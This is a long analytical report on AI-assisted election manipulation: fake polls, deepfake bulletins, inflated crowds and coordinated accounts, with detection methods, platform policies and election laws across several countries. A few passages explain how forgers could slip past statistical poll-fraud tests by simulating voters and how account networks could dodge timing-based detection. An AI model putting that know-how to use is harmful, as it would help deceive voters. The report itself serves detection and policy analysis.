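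Another video from the account behind the fake Connolly bulletin gave a false result, with a deepfake of the RTÉ presenter Claire Byrne announcing that 56% of the ballots coming in were spoilt. It was online days before anybody had voted. Some Irish campaigners were urging people to spoil their ballots in protest at the choice of candidates, and the figure made it look as if most voters were doing so. The actual number, 213,738, was a record, but according to ISD it was close to 13% of the total, so anyone who believed the video had a reason to distrust the real count.

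In Pakistan in February 2024, supporters of Imran Khan, the imprisoned former prime minister, openly used AI to claim victory. Toma mentions a video that combined an AI version of Khan with old footage and showed him declaring that he had won. His party presented the speech as AI-generated, so listeners knew that the voice was synthetic and who was making the claim. They could judge it as they would any politician's claim on election night. The claim was also partly right, since candidates backed by his party had won more seats than any other group, though not a majority.

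Listeners can learn from the label on such a speech how the recording was made, but not whether the candidate has won. A candidate can falsely claim victory in a genuine voice, and an honest party could use a cloned voice to report an accurate count. Disclosure is most useful against fakes like the Irish and Argentine ones, which work only if people believe that a particular person said the words.

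### Defeats that look like fraud

A false expectation of victory can be useful even to a candidate who is certain to lose, because it makes the defeat look suspicious. Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose a voter thinks there is a chance *r* that someone will rig the election against her candidate, and that rigging always succeeds. She also thinks that in an honest count the candidate would win with probability *w*. Once the candidate has lost, she should put the chance that somebody rigged the election at

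*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*))

The table gives the results for a trusting voter, who starts with a 1% suspicion, and a warier one, who starts with 5%.

| Chance of winning an honest count, as the voter saw it | Suspicion after defeat, starting from 1% | Suspicion after defeat, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 2% | 10% |
| 90% | 9% | 34% |
| 99% | 50% | 84% |

Both voters reasoned correctly from a false belief about who was ahead. The same official result changes almost nothing for someone who expected to lose, but it persuades someone who was sure of winning that there was probably fraud. Voters can guard against this by doubting the forecast as well as the count. If the warier voter had allowed a one-in-three chance that the 99% figure was worthless and the race was really even, her suspicion of fraud would have risen to only 23%.

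Surprised losers are voters who expected their candidate to win and then saw them lose. Supporters of losing candidates generally trust elections less than supporters of winners do, and the formula predicts that surprised losers should trust them least. A survey comparing surprised with unsurprised losers is not enough to prove that surprise caused the distrust. People who expected to win despite the polls may have ignored them because they already distrusted pollsters, the press and officials. A better test would randomly assign some voters to see a favourable poll before the election and ask everyone afterwards whether the count was fair.

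Honest information can also leave the losing side surprised. Kalshi gave Abdul El-Sayed a 97% chance of winning in Michigan. After he lost, a supporter who took those odds literally and had started with a 5% suspicion of fraud should have thought fraud more likely than not.

An organised network in Moldova seems to have planned for this effect. Before the parliamentary election of September 2025, an undercover BBC reporter joined a secretly Russian-funded group that paid people to post propaganda against the pro-European governing party. The group also had recruits conduct a supposed poll for an organisation that did not exist, and an organiser suggested that the results could be used to challenge the election outcome. The governing party won with about half of the vote.

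The Moldovan poll did not need AI, since recruits could ask people likely to give the answers the organisers wanted. It could also work without convincing undecided voters, as long as the losing side's supporters remembered it after the count. That makes the plan easier than trying to win votes, because people more readily accept a poll that favours their own party. The BBC's reporting is good evidence of the intention, but it did not measure how many Moldovans came to doubt the result because of the poll.

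False evidence of cheating can then reinforce the suspicion. Aman found that, on the night before Bangladesh's 2024 vote and on polling day, some accounts passed off old videos as new evidence of rigging, while others used old pictures of long queues to suggest that the election was going well. Voters who already expected their side to win would have had more reason to believe the rigging videos.

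### The last hours

Releasing a fake closer to the vote leaves less time for a correction to reach people, but also less time for the fake to spread. A forger with a large network can wait until the night before the vote, as the makers of the Macri video did, but one who relies on strangers to share a clip has to start earlier and risk a denial.

Platforms respond too slowly to stop fakes that appear the evening before a vote, though a response within 24 hours is still useful against one that appears a week earlier. In *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?*, O'Brien and Culloty (2026) report that their team flagged 177 items to platforms around the Irish election through a channel meant for urgent cases. The platforms generally dealt with an item within 24 hours if they acted at all, and TikTok, the fastest, took six hours on average. Many items stayed up for days.

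Many countries also restrict campaigning just before a vote, and some ban new polls. These silence periods are meant to give voters time to think, but they restrain candidates and broadcasters, who can be identified and punished, much more than anonymous accounts. PRO argued that the Macri video broke the silence period in Buenos Aires. A candidate can correct a fake withdrawal by saying "I am still standing", but adding "so vote for me" may break the same rule. Election officials are the safest people to make the correction, and the Buenos Aires judges told the city's electoral body to publicise their ruling.

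Once people have voted, there is seldom a remedy. A losing candidate such as Begum would have to show that she lost because of the fake, which is hard because ballots are secret. Courts can annul an election, as Romania's did in 2024. But voters in the new election already know who came first in the annulled one, and that is a stronger signal of who will win than any fake poll.

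## Detecting false polls, crowds and accounts

Courts rarely order a new election because of a fake, so protection depends mostly on people detecting it before the vote. They can examine the figures in a poll or the pixels of a photograph. They can also look for outside records that would exist if the poll or photograph were genuine, such as a survey company's interview log or another photograph of the same square. AI makes fakes harder to detect by close examination, but it helps forgers much less with planting records in other people's files.

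### Questions for a pollster

The main poll databases left out Median Strategies because it did not explain where its figures came from. It claimed to have used a voter file, a list of registered voters, and to have hired a vendor to do part of the interviewing. According to Peoples and colleagues, Mary Radcliffe of FiftyPlusOne noticed that the Wisconsin release named neither the source of the file nor the vendor, and Median ignored her questions.

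The missing details alone proved little, since real pollsters also often publish polls with little information about their methods. A new firm's failure to answer questions is stronger evidence, because a firm that wants to be taken seriously has every reason to reply.

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) has the most detailed list of what a pollster should reveal. Its *Disclosure Standards* require pollsters, when they release results, to name the sponsor, the original source of the money if that is someone else, and the supplier of the sample. They must also give the polling dates, the exact questions, the weighting method and any checks for bots. They have 30 days to answer requests for other details, such as how a panel recruits its members.

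AAPOR revised these rules in June 2026 to deal with AI. Under *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), only humans count as participants, and researchers should not call data created through AI a "poll" or "survey", so Aaru's maternal health "survey" would now need another name. Anyone who mixes AI-generated answers with real ones must tell readers and report the number of human responses.

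The rules make honest pollsters easier to check, but they cannot stop anyone from lying. AAPOR can censure researchers who hide their methods, even if they are not members, but censure is no threat to someone with an anonymous website and no career in polling. The timetable also suits academic research better than elections, because researchers may withhold their data on individual respondents for up to a year. Wedgewood could have cited this rule when FiftyPlusOne asked for the file that exposed it.

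Radcliffe feared that a fake firm might give her plausible answers, and Wedgewood did. The most useful questions are therefore those whose answers someone else can confirm. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a firm weighted its data as it describes, but a company that supposedly supplied 600 respondents can confirm whether it supplied them. AAPOR's code requires researchers to keep client information confidential unless the client agrees to release it, so an aggregator would need the pollster's permission to contact the supplier. If the pollster refused, the aggregator would have a good reason to leave the poll out.

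After the Median affair, AAPOR advised journalists to be especially careful with novel or unexpected results. That advice would have helped with the Los Angeles poll but not with the Wisconsin one, which resembled the genuine polls. On the Strength In Numbers podcast, Radcliffe said social media accounts should republish only verified polls and link to the source instead of posting screenshots. Her advice is better suited to how the Median polls spread.

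### How statisticians caught Research 2000

The liberal website Daily Kos hired Research 2000, a polling firm whose clients included newspapers and television stations, to run a weekly national poll. About a year and a half later, Grebner, Weissman and Weissman (2010) showed in *R2K polls* that the figures could not have come from random samples. They did not have the firm's raw data and worked mainly from the breakdowns by sex and party that Daily Kos had published.

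They first compared the percentages of men and women who viewed various politicians and parties favourably. Whether the men's figure is odd or even should have no bearing on whether the women's is, so the two should both be odd or both be even about half the time. In Research 2000's polls they matched in 776 of 778 pairs, which is as likely by chance as 776 heads in 778 tosses of a fair coin.

Next they looked for the random variation that small samples always produce. If *F*% of a group view a politician favourably and *U*% unfavourably, the margin between the two figures varies from sample to sample with a variance of

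(100 × (*F* + *U*) − (*F* − *U*)²) / *N*

where *N* is the number of people in the group. In the first week, Research 2000 reported that 68% of about 600 independents viewed Barack Obama favourably and 25% unfavourably, which gives a variance of 12.4. Among about 120 supporters of other parties, the figures were 69% and 23%, which gives 59.0. The variance of the difference between the two groups' margins is the sum, 71.4, so that difference should typically have moved up or down by more than eight points.

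Over 60 weeks, the expected variance averaged 80.5, but the variance in the published figures was only 9.9. Honest polling would produce a variance that low less than once in 10¹⁶ attempts.

The third clue was that the headline figures rarely stayed the same from week to week. They often moved by one point, but a real poll would show no change at least as often as a one-point rise. People who make up random sequences tend to avoid repeats, so this pattern suggests that a person made up the numbers. Grebner and colleagues said only that they did not know how the firm had produced them.

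The variation in the headline figures looked normal for the first 60 weeks, so the breakdowns were essential to the analysis. The site's founder, Markos Moulitsas, wrote on Daily Kos that the fraud would have stayed hidden if he had not published them. When he asked for the raw data, the firm promised to send it, at one point blamed broken computers for the delay, and then refused. Daily Kos sued, and the two sides settled before any court ruled on the evidence. Research Live's *Research 2000 pays thousands to settle Daily Kos case* reports that the firm paid $9,000 in April 2011 and was late with the next instalment.

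### When too little variation is suspicious

The same reasoning works for headline figures if a firm has published enough of them. For a candidate near 50%, the share in a random sample of *n* people varies with a standard deviation of √(2,500 / *n*) points, which is about 2 points for a sample of 600. Suppose a firm publishes twenty independent polls of 600 people in a steady race, and the candidate's share varies by only 0.5 points. To test this, multiply the number of polls minus one by the observed variance and divide by the expected variance:

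19 × 0.25 / 4.17 = 1.14

For honest polls, the result should be around 19. Under the chi-squared distribution, which describes its chance variation, the probability of a result of 1.14 or less is about 1 in 400 million. Real changes in opinion only add variation, so they make the test less likely to flag polls as false.

| Number of polls | Chance that honest polls vary by 0.5 points or less |
|---|---|
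| 3 | 1 in 17 |
| 5 | 1 in 150 |
| 10 | 1 in 24,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 400 million |

The test could not have caught Median, which published too few polls of any one race. It can also cast suspicion on honest firms, because weighting makes polls vary less. For example, some samples contain too many Democrats by chance, and weighting by party corrects this. Wang (2024), in *Herding, or judgment?*, simulated an electorate that is 45% Democratic-leaning, 45% Republican-leaning and 10% independent, where 90% of leaners vote for their own side. With weighting by party, polls of 600 people in this electorate should vary by only about 1.3 points. The weighting raises the probability that twenty honest polls vary by only 0.5 points from 1 in 400 million to about 1 in 230,000. If pollsters weight by past vote and 95% of people vote the same way again, the probability is about 1 in 500.

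NBC10 Boston's *A lot of state poll results show ties* (2024) analysed 321 polls of the seven swing states in 2024, with an average of 863 respondents. Even if every state had been tied, chance alone should have produced about 32 polls with a lead of more than five points, but there were only nine. The article gives similar weighting as a likelier cause than herding, in which pollsters adjust their results to match other firms'.

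AAPOR (2025) later reached the same conclusion. In the last two weeks of the campaign, the gap between the candidates in swing-state polls varied by 2.3 points, down from 3.3 in 2020. That is about two-thirds of the 3.4 points expected for unweighted random samples of 863 people, close to the reduction in Wang's simulation. To test for herding, AAPOR compared each firm's polls with other firms' polls from the week before and the week after. A firm that copies should be closer to the earlier polls, because the later ones have not been published yet. Only one firm's polls were closer to the earlier ones.

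Unusually low variation is therefore a good reason to ask for raw data but not enough to accuse a firm of fraud.

A forger can also pass these tests by inventing voters instead of percentages. A short program can create 600 imaginary voters, give each a sex, an age and a party, and choose each vote at random with plausible odds. The resulting tables vary by the right amount, repeat figures as often as they should, and show no suspicious link between the results for men and women. Research 2000's forger would have needed some statistics and programming to do this, but a language model can now supply both.

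Wedgewood's file was still too tidy, but a more careful forger could also copy the untidiness of real samples. Pollfish's interview numbers were much harder to imitate.

### Crowds, watermarks and signed records

A fake crowd is easiest to disprove when the forger has altered real footage. Munmun could compare the enlarged march in Dhaka with news pictures of the same street. A fully generated scene has no original, so fact-checkers have to compare it with the place it supposedly shows. The fake picture of Wigan contained some real landmarks, but Full Fact pointed out that much of the area was a closed building site. Fact-checkers have even less to check when the fake shows a single voter, because a fruit seller beside a plain stall could be almost anywhere.

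Full Fact also found a SynthID watermark in the Wigan picture, which linked it to OpenAI's tools. SynthID, which Google developed, is a pattern that an AI tool spreads through an image's pixels as it generates them. People cannot see the pattern, but the right software can detect it. C2PA, a standard that technology and media companies developed, instead uses a record attached to the file, which lists how a camera or program made and edited the picture. A digital signature makes later tampering detectable.

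| Signal | What it shows | What it leaves open | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID watermark | An AI tool that uses SynthID made or altered the image | Who made the image, and whether it misleads | The forger uses a tool without SynthID or damages the image enough to hide the pattern |
| C2PA record | What the signer states about the file's history, and whether anyone has changed the file since | Whether the signer is honest and the caption is true | Someone takes a screenshot, or a website discards the record on upload |

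A missing watermark proves very little about whether a picture is real. If half of suspicious crowd pictures are fake, 60% of the fakes carry a readable watermark, and none of the real pictures do, a picture without a watermark still has a 29% chance of being fake. If only 20% of the fakes carry one, the chance is 44%.

A watermark can also mislead, because a photographer who uses an AI tool to remove a lamp post may leave one on a picture of a real crowd. An opponent could edit a real photo this way on purpose and present the watermark as proof that the crowd was fake. C2PA is more useful than a watermark to a campaign that has drawn a real crowd, because the photographer can publish the original file with its signed record.

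Other detectors look for statistical traces that image generators leave, and people tend to use them when an image has no watermark. The share of alarms that are false depends on the detector's error rates and on how rare fakes are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real pictures. Among 1,000 rally photographs that include 20 fakes, it would flag 18 fakes and 49 real pictures, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms would be false. Real error rates change with each new generator and each time someone compresses an image. A false alarm is especially harmful with crowds, because it gives a politician apparently scientific support for dismissing a rival's rally.

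### Accounts that no longer repeat themselves

The simplest way to find coordinated accounts is to look for copied posts. One method splits each post into overlapping three-word sequences and counts how many of them two posts share. "Rivera packed the hall tonight and she is going to win" contains nine such sequences. If a second account changes "tonight" to "today", six of the nine remain and the copying is obvious. If a language model rewrites the post as "Full house for Rivera this evening, this race is hers", the two posts share none.

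Software can compare the meaning of posts instead of their wording, but real supporters who attended the same rally will also write that the hall was full and that Rivera is going to win. A method loose enough to catch rewritten posts will therefore also flag honest people.

An account's behaviour is harder to disguise than its wording. If two unconnected accounts each post at 10 random minutes of the day, they will post in the same minute about 0.07 times a day on average, so eight shared minutes in a day would be very unlikely to happen by chance. Investigators have to allow for events such as televised debates, when thousands of real people post at once. The network that Graphika found in Colombia was easy to spot because its accounts posted roughly every minute around the clock. A more careful operator can program each account to stop posting at night and to post at irregular times.

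But hiding the coordination can make it less useful. In the earlier example of a mayoral candidate, 500 accounts raised the number of posts from 200 to 2,200 in an hour, enough to affect a trending list. Spread over a week, those 2,000 extra posts would add only about 12 an hour, too few for anyone to notice. A sudden surge therefore leaves evidence in the timing, but operators who only want to fill the replies under news stories with supportive comments do not need one and are harder to catch.

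Platforms can also see the devices, telephone numbers and internet addresses behind accounts, which outsiders cannot. The New York Times therefore could not use these records to check TikTok's conclusion that the 304 accounts with AI-made Trump supporters belonged to spammers. Outsiders can still look for contradictions in an account's past posts. These are more likely when a persona has posted for months, as when one presenter's accent changed between videos, though a language model with a stored memory will make fewer such mistakes.

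### Whether warnings work

Detecting a fake can keep it from spreading, but it helps people who have already seen the fake only if a warning changes what they believe. Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025), in *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, tested whether warnings do this with 1,018 people in the Netherlands. Each saw a social media post with a false AI-generated image about climate change or immigration, such as the Frisian Islands under water. One group saw no warning. The others saw a warning that the image was AI-generated and the claim misleading. The wording was the same for all of them, but the warning was attributed to an AI system, to fact-checkers or to other users in a community note.

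| Warning | Credibility of the image (1 to 7) | Belief in the false claim (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.72 | 3.07 |
| AI label | 3.50 | 2.84 |
| Fact-check label | 3.46 | 2.76 |
| Community note | 3.33 | 2.69 |

All three warnings lowered both averages, but the differences were not statistically significant. On immigration alone, community notes significantly reduced belief in the false claim, from 3.31 to 2.56. They also reduced the image's credibility most among people with strong anti-immigration views, who were the most inclined to find it credible. On climate change, no warning had a significant effect.

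The researchers conclude that labels have limited impact overall, but their study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. The fall in credibility was between 0.13 and 0.23 standard deviations, and each person rated only one image. In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan had 877 German Instagram users rate twelve images each and found a significant fall of about 0.27 standard deviations. It made little difference whether the label read "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

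Pawelczyk and colleagues were mainly concerned that labelling some fakes might make people trust unlabelled ones. Six of the twelve images were AI-generated or AI-altered, and the groups with labels saw them on three of those six. On a scale from 0 to 1, labels reduced belief that the pictured event had happened by about 0.09 for labelled images, while belief rose by 0.019 for unlabelled ones. The rise was statistically significant for real photographs (0.024) but not for unlabelled fakes (0.011). They warn that their experiment was too small to tell whether those last two figures really differ.

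If these effects held on a real platform, labels would reduce average belief in fakes as long as the platform labelled more than about 11% to 17% of them. The increased trust in real photographs is also useful when politicians call genuine crowds fake. But the participants were young, with an average age of 31, and few were on the political right, so other voters may react differently.

Neither experiment included a false poll or asked who would win an election. A label such as "AI-generated" would not help much with most invented polls, because a person can make up the figures without AI, and an honest pollster may use AI to draw a chart. Readers need to know whether the pollster interviewed anyone.

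The laboratory elections by Boukouras and colleagues suggest that even a clear warning about polls only partly works. Voters who knew they were seeing one candidate's best results corrected for less than half of the exaggeration. Those polls were genuine, though, and people may discount a poll more heavily if they learn that someone made it up. On the other hand, the laboratory voters got the warning along with the polls, while people who saw Wedgewood's polls had up to four months to get used to them before the firm confessed.

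A correction is probably more effective if it replaces the false figure with a better one. Voters in Los Angeles who learned that Bass's double-digit lead was invented could look for another poll. Mississippi apparently had no other recent poll, so after Wedgewood confessed, voters had reason to disregard the four-point gap but no other figure to use instead.

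## Platform rules and election law

Fact-checkers can expose a fake, but only someone with authority over its publisher can remove it or punish its maker, and they need a rule that covers it. Platforms and lawmakers wrote most of their election rules to protect voting procedures and the likenesses of real people, and an invented poll doesn't mislead voters about either.

### What the platforms' rules cover

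Meta has the clearest rule against false claims that a candidate has withdrawn. Under its *Misinformation* policy, Meta removes false claims about whether a candidate is running and about when, where and how to vote. The rule applies to photocards as well as deepfakes. The policy's list of prohibited claims does not include claims about polls, crowds or who is winning.

Users must also disclose photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio that they have created or altered digitally. The rule covers the enlarged march in Dhaka and the synthetic Bangladeshi voters, but not still pictures such as the fake crowds in Wigan and Delhi. Meta may label a picture itself if it sees a particularly high risk of deceiving the public. Under its *Inauthentic behaviour* policy, Meta removes coordinated networks whatever they post, so it does not have to decide whether a candidate is really popular.

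Paid advertisements have stricter rules. Meta (2026) announced that it would block new political ads in the last week of the US midterm campaign, because there might not be enough time to contest new claims. But ads that had already appeared could continue, so a false poll first shown eight days before the vote could have run until polling day. Meta also requires political advertisers to get authorisation and show who paid, which is probably a bigger obstacle to an anonymous forger than the block on new ads.

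TikTok's rules are broader. The version in force until September 2026 appears in TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing with the state's attorney general. TikTok banned AI content that misled people about a matter of public importance, such as a fake political endorsement or a clip that imitated a real news source. It also banned secret coordination to promote a candidate, and posing as a fake person or organisation to mislead people. A genuine video of a concert crowd captioned as a political protest could stay on the site, but TikTok would not recommend it to users.

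TikTok's new guidelines took effect on 24 September, according to 黃 (2026) in *TikTok投入逾400萬美元 擴大AI素養教育並測試新一代垃圾內容偵測系統*. Rodrigue (2026) reports in *TikTok AI disclosure policy* that creators must still label realistic AI-generated people and scenes, and that TikTok bans AI content that could seriously mislead people about public issues. AI-written captions and scripts need no label.

YouTube's *Elections misinformation policies* list doctored footage of a candidate dropping out as an example of banned content. The example concerns technical manipulation, so a presenter who announces a false withdrawal without doctoring footage may not break the rule, unless YouTube decides the claim could discourage people from voting. Creators must also disclose altered or synthetic content. A first offence usually brings only a warning, which will not deter someone who opens a channel to post one video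 the night before a vote.

Duong (2025), in *YouTube allows claims of fraud in Brazilian elections*, reports that YouTube also removed its explicit ban on false claims about the integrity of past elections. Brazil's elections had been the last example listed in the ban.

X's *Civic Integrity* (2025) covers false information about how to vote, voter suppression and intimidation, but does not mention false claims that a candidate has withdrawn. X reserves its warning label for "critical escalations" and sends other reports to Community Notes, where users write and rate corrections. Its *Authenticity* policy (2025) bans manipulated media that could cause widespread confusion on public issues, which probably covers the Macri video and a convincing fake crowd. If X cannot reliably tell whether a clip is misleading, it may do nothing. The policy also bans fake personas that deceive people and groups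 of accounts that push topics onto trending lists.

| Fake | Meta | TikTok | YouTube | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented poll | No specific rule | No specific rule, but posing as a fake organisation broke the 2025–26 rules | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Inflated crowd | Users must disclose video; Meta may label pictures | Label required; banned if seriously misleading | Creator must disclose if realistic | Banned if likely to cause widespread confusion |
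| Invented voter | Users must disclose video | Label required; banned if seriously misleading | Creator must disclose if realistic | Fake accounts banned; unclear for a video on a real account |
| False withdrawal | Removed | Fake statements by public figures broke the 2025–26 rules | Removed if someone doctored the footage | Banned if manipulated media could cause widespread confusion |

The platform rules that come closest to covering invented polls are about the publisher's identity. Median Strategies posed as a polling organisation, so a platform with a rule like TikTok's could have closed its account. Karen Bass's campaign posted the same figures under its own name, which would not have broken such a rule. The only polls X's policy mentions are those that users vote in on X itself, and it bans inflating their votes.

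Platforms have practical reasons not to judge polling figures. Moderators can check with election officials whether a candidate is still running, but they would need the pollster's records to check a poll. A narrower rule could require accounts that publish new polls to name the pollster and link to its methods. Moderators could enforce that rule without deciding who is ahead, though a careful forger could comply with it.

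### How well platforms enforce the rules

The most detailed evidence on whether users label AI-generated campaign videos comes from Bangladesh. Toma checked Facebook and TikTok in June 2025, and Abrar and Islam checked three platforms in January 2026.

| Sample | Videos | Share without an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, June 2025 | 70 | 100% |
| TikTok, June 2025 | 26 | 35% |
| Facebook, January 2026 | 576 | 60% |
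| YouTube, January 2026 | 181 | 94.48% |
| TikTok, January 2026 | 50 | 100% |

These figures do not show a trend, because the January sample included only pages that regularly posted AI content and their linked accounts, and all 50 TikTok videos came from two accounts. They do show that someone could post such videos repeatedly without labels. Even when Facebook videos were labelled, the "AI info" notice appeared only in the main app, not on a computer or in Facebook Lite, a smaller version of the app.

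European evidence also suggests that unlabelled AI videos are common. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) found that only 16.5% of AI-generated misinformation carried a visible label. AI Forensics' *Agentic AI Accounts* found that accounts posting AI content in bulk on TikTok left half of it unlabelled, and estimated that TikTok itself labelled less than 1.38% of AI content. TikTok reports having labelled more than 3 billion videos worldwide, according to 黃, but that count does not measure the share of AI videos the platform missed.

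The main weakness is that platforms rely on users to label their own videos. The Oversight Board (2026), an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found that a video on Meta's platforms got the standard label only if the user disclosed the use of AI or someone referred the video to Meta's policy team. It called these methods "neither robust nor comprehensive enough". A user who wants viewers to mistake a synthetic voter for a real one has good reason not to disclose the use of AI.

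Platforms do not consistently enforce their rules on fake engagement. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that studies online manipulation, bought fake engagement and checked how much stayed up. Platforms removed just over half of the fake accounts on average, but Instagram and TikTok removed only a small share. Most of the purchased engagement stayed up on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, while X and YouTube removed the most.

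Bangladesh's main election law banned false or misleading AI content intended to mislead voters, according to Prothom Alo's *AI-generated videos spread disinformation online, authorities yet to act*. The ban applied to parties, candidates and anyone acting on their behalf. The election code separately banned the use of AI with "dishonest intent" in campaigning.

By the middle of January 2026, less than a month before the vote, nobody had reported any action under these rules. The government had set up four email addresses and a hotline for complaints. On 14 January the army warned the public about AI-generated videos of soldiers. One such video, in which a man in army uniform urged people to support a party, was still online four days later with more than a million views.

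The law's wording may have made it harder to enforce. Activists who make videos on their own initiative, as the first pro-Jamaat group said it did, could argue that they are not acting on the party's behalf. It is also hard to decide whether "I will vote for Jamaat" is a false claim when the woman saying it does not exist. Jyotirmoy Barua, a Supreme Court lawyer, told Abrar and Islam that the law lacked clarity and that the Election Commission should have required labels. A label rule would be easier to apply because officials would only have to establish that someone had used AI.

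India's labelling rules have not kept unlabelled AI content out of election campaigns. Before the 2025 Bihar state election, India's Election Commission required parties to put a label covering at least 10% of the screen on AI-generated campaign material. Government rules on labelling and tracing AI content followed in February 2026. The Quint's *AI Videos Spread Unchecked During State Elections, Defying Labelling Rules* (2026) found at least 19 unlabelled AI visuals between January and April.

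### Laws on polls

Several countries regulate polls directly. Their laws predate generative AI, but they cover invented figures better than most rules on deepfakes do.

| Country | Before or when publishing a poll | When the law restricts publication |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Register the poll with the electoral courts at least five days earlier | Exit polls, until voting ends |
| France | File a notice on methods with the polling commission | All new polls, the day before each round and on polling day |
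| India | No registration | Exit polls, from the start of voting until half an hour after it ends; opinion polls on television, in the last 48 hours |
| South Korea | Register the poll with a national commission on election surveys | New polls, from six days before the vote |
| Taiwan | Publish who ran and paid for the poll, the dates, sampling method, sample size and error | All polls, in the last ten days |

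Brazil's Elections Law of 1997 requires a pollster to register who paid for a poll, how much it cost, the full questionnaire and the sampling plan. Publishing an unregistered poll can bring a fine of 53,205 to 106,410 reais. Publishing a fraudulent poll is a crime punishable by a sentence of six months to a year and a fine.

An anonymous website like Median's would have broken the registration rule with its first poll, even if nobody could prove that it had made up the figures. A forger as persistent as Wedgewood might manage to register, but would have to supply a company, a statistician and an invoice, which investigators could trace. Readers cannot use registration to confirm a percentage, because electoral officials do not check results in advance and pollsters usually register a poll before the results exist.

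France's polling commission, created in 1977, publishes pollsters' notices and can order corrections. But French law defines a poll as a survey that questions a sample of people, so a poll simulated by a language model, with no human respondents, appears to fall outside the definition. The law would then regulate it less strictly than a real poll.

During a campaign, Taiwan's Civil Servants Election and Recall Act bars anyone from publishing or quoting material that looks like a poll unless it includes the required details. This wording covers simulated and invented polls. Parties and candidates may still publish their own estimates, so a campaign could call an invented figure an estimate. In December 2023 a Taiwanese court ordered the detention of a journalist whom prosecutors suspected of making up presidential polls on instructions from China.

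A French law of 2018 allows judges to act against false claims as well as unregistered polls. In the three months before a national election, a judge can order a platform or website to stop the spread of false claims that could affect the vote, and must decide within 48 hours. The spread must be deliberate, massive and either artificial or automated, as when coordinated accounts promote a fake poll. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, limited the power to obviously false claims. A wrong date for the election would qualify, but a poll from an unknown firm probably would not, because a judge could seldom establish within 48 hours that the firm had interviewed nobody.

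### Whether silence periods work

The best evidence supports keeping results secret until everyone has voted, because French turnout fell when voters could learn the likely result early. But a national ban cannot stop foreign publishers from releasing exit polls, as Belgian and Swiss media did during the 2017 French election.

India's exit-poll ban has a similar purpose. Indian general elections take place in several phases, and the ban lasts until the final phase ends. In 2024, that was more than six weeks after the first phase. A true exit poll from an early phase could influence millions of people who had not yet voted.

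The evidence for banning ordinary polls in the last days before an election is much weaker. Polls can help voters coordinate, and a ban takes that help away from everyone who obeys it. A ban also leaves more room for fakes, because once the latest honest polls are a week old, some voters will treat a fake as the only current figure. The shifts in Lima after about a week without new polls suggest that voters would pay attention to such a figure.

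A ban on publishing new polls can still help moderators and officials. Any "new poll" that appears during the ban is illegal even if it is genuine, so they could act on the date alone. This works best where the ban is short and the authorities can reach the publisher.

The length of the ban also raises a free speech question. France used to ban polls for a week before elections, but its highest court of appeal ruled in 2001 that this violated the freedom of expression protected by the European Convention on Human Rights. Parliament then shortened the ban.

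### Laws on AI and political advertising

By mid-2025, 25 American states had passed laws on AI in elections, according to Toma. Texas and Minnesota banned certain political deepfakes for a set period before a vote, and the other 23 required disclosure. These laws mostly concern depictions of real people. Texas, for example, defines a deepfake as a deceptive video that appears to show a real person doing something that did not happen. That definition would cover a fake video of Connolly announcing her withdrawal, but not an invented Hindu voter or a table of false percentages.

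Brazil and South Korea have wider bans. In 2024, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court prohibited synthetic audio or video of a living, dead or fictitious person intended to help or harm a candidate. South Korea prohibits realistic AI-generated campaign material in the last 90 days before an election. Both bans cover synthetic voters, but Brazil's did not prevent deepfake endorsements that drew millions of views in 2026.

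The European Union's AI Act requires those who publish a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial, and providers of AI tools to mark their output in a form that software can detect. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving tools already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks.

The disclosure duty has two gaps that matter for faked momentum. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events. The enlarged march in Dhaka would qualify, but a company could argue that a wholly invented fruit seller does not resemble any real person. The Act also exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, and an unpaid supporter might qualify. AI-written text on matters of public interest must also be disclosed, unless a person has reviewed it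 and someone takes editorial responsibility. A forger who reviewed an AI-written poll report and published it under an editor's name could claim this exemption, although other laws might still apply.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover if they fail. Regulators can therefore act on a pattern, such as a platform's failure to remove coordinated accounts, without proving that any one post was false. But investigations are slow. The Commission opened its case on TikTok and the Romanian election in December 2024, and it was still open almost two years later.

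Since October 2025, EU rules on political advertising have required each ad to carry a label and show who paid for it. In the three months before an election, sponsors from outside the EU may not pay for political ads. A false poll run as an ad must name its sponsor, but the rules do not require anyone to check the figures. They also do not cover posts that people share for free.

Meta announced that it would stop accepting political ads in the EU. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap Hungary 2026* (2026) nevertheless found 121 ads promoting five AI-generated videos on one Facebook page between 20 February and 10 April 2026, shortly before Hungary's parliamentary election. Meta classified all 121 ads as political. The case suggests that a ban on political ads works only if the platform recognises them in time.

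### Satire, free speech and honest polls

Many AI-generated political videos are jokes, and the makers of deceptive ones can claim theirs are too. WITNESS's *Public Comment to OSB on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026) describes a Hungarian TikTok page that called its content satire while also posting videos that supported political claims about forced conscription in Ukraine. The EU's AI Act allows obvious satire to carry a less intrusive disclosure. This compromise is reasonable, but it does not help when someone else shares a joke with a serious caption, as may have happened with the Wigan crowd.

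American courts have been more hostile to such laws. California passed one law against deceptive election content and another that required large platforms to block or label some of it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged both laws. The first exempted parody only if it was labeled, and a label large enough to comply would have filled the screen of his video. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down both laws, the first because it violated freedom of speech and the second because it conflicted with the federal law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts.

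Courts can also limit disclosure laws. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they handled certain categories of content. TikTok noted the ruling when it left those categories out of its filing.

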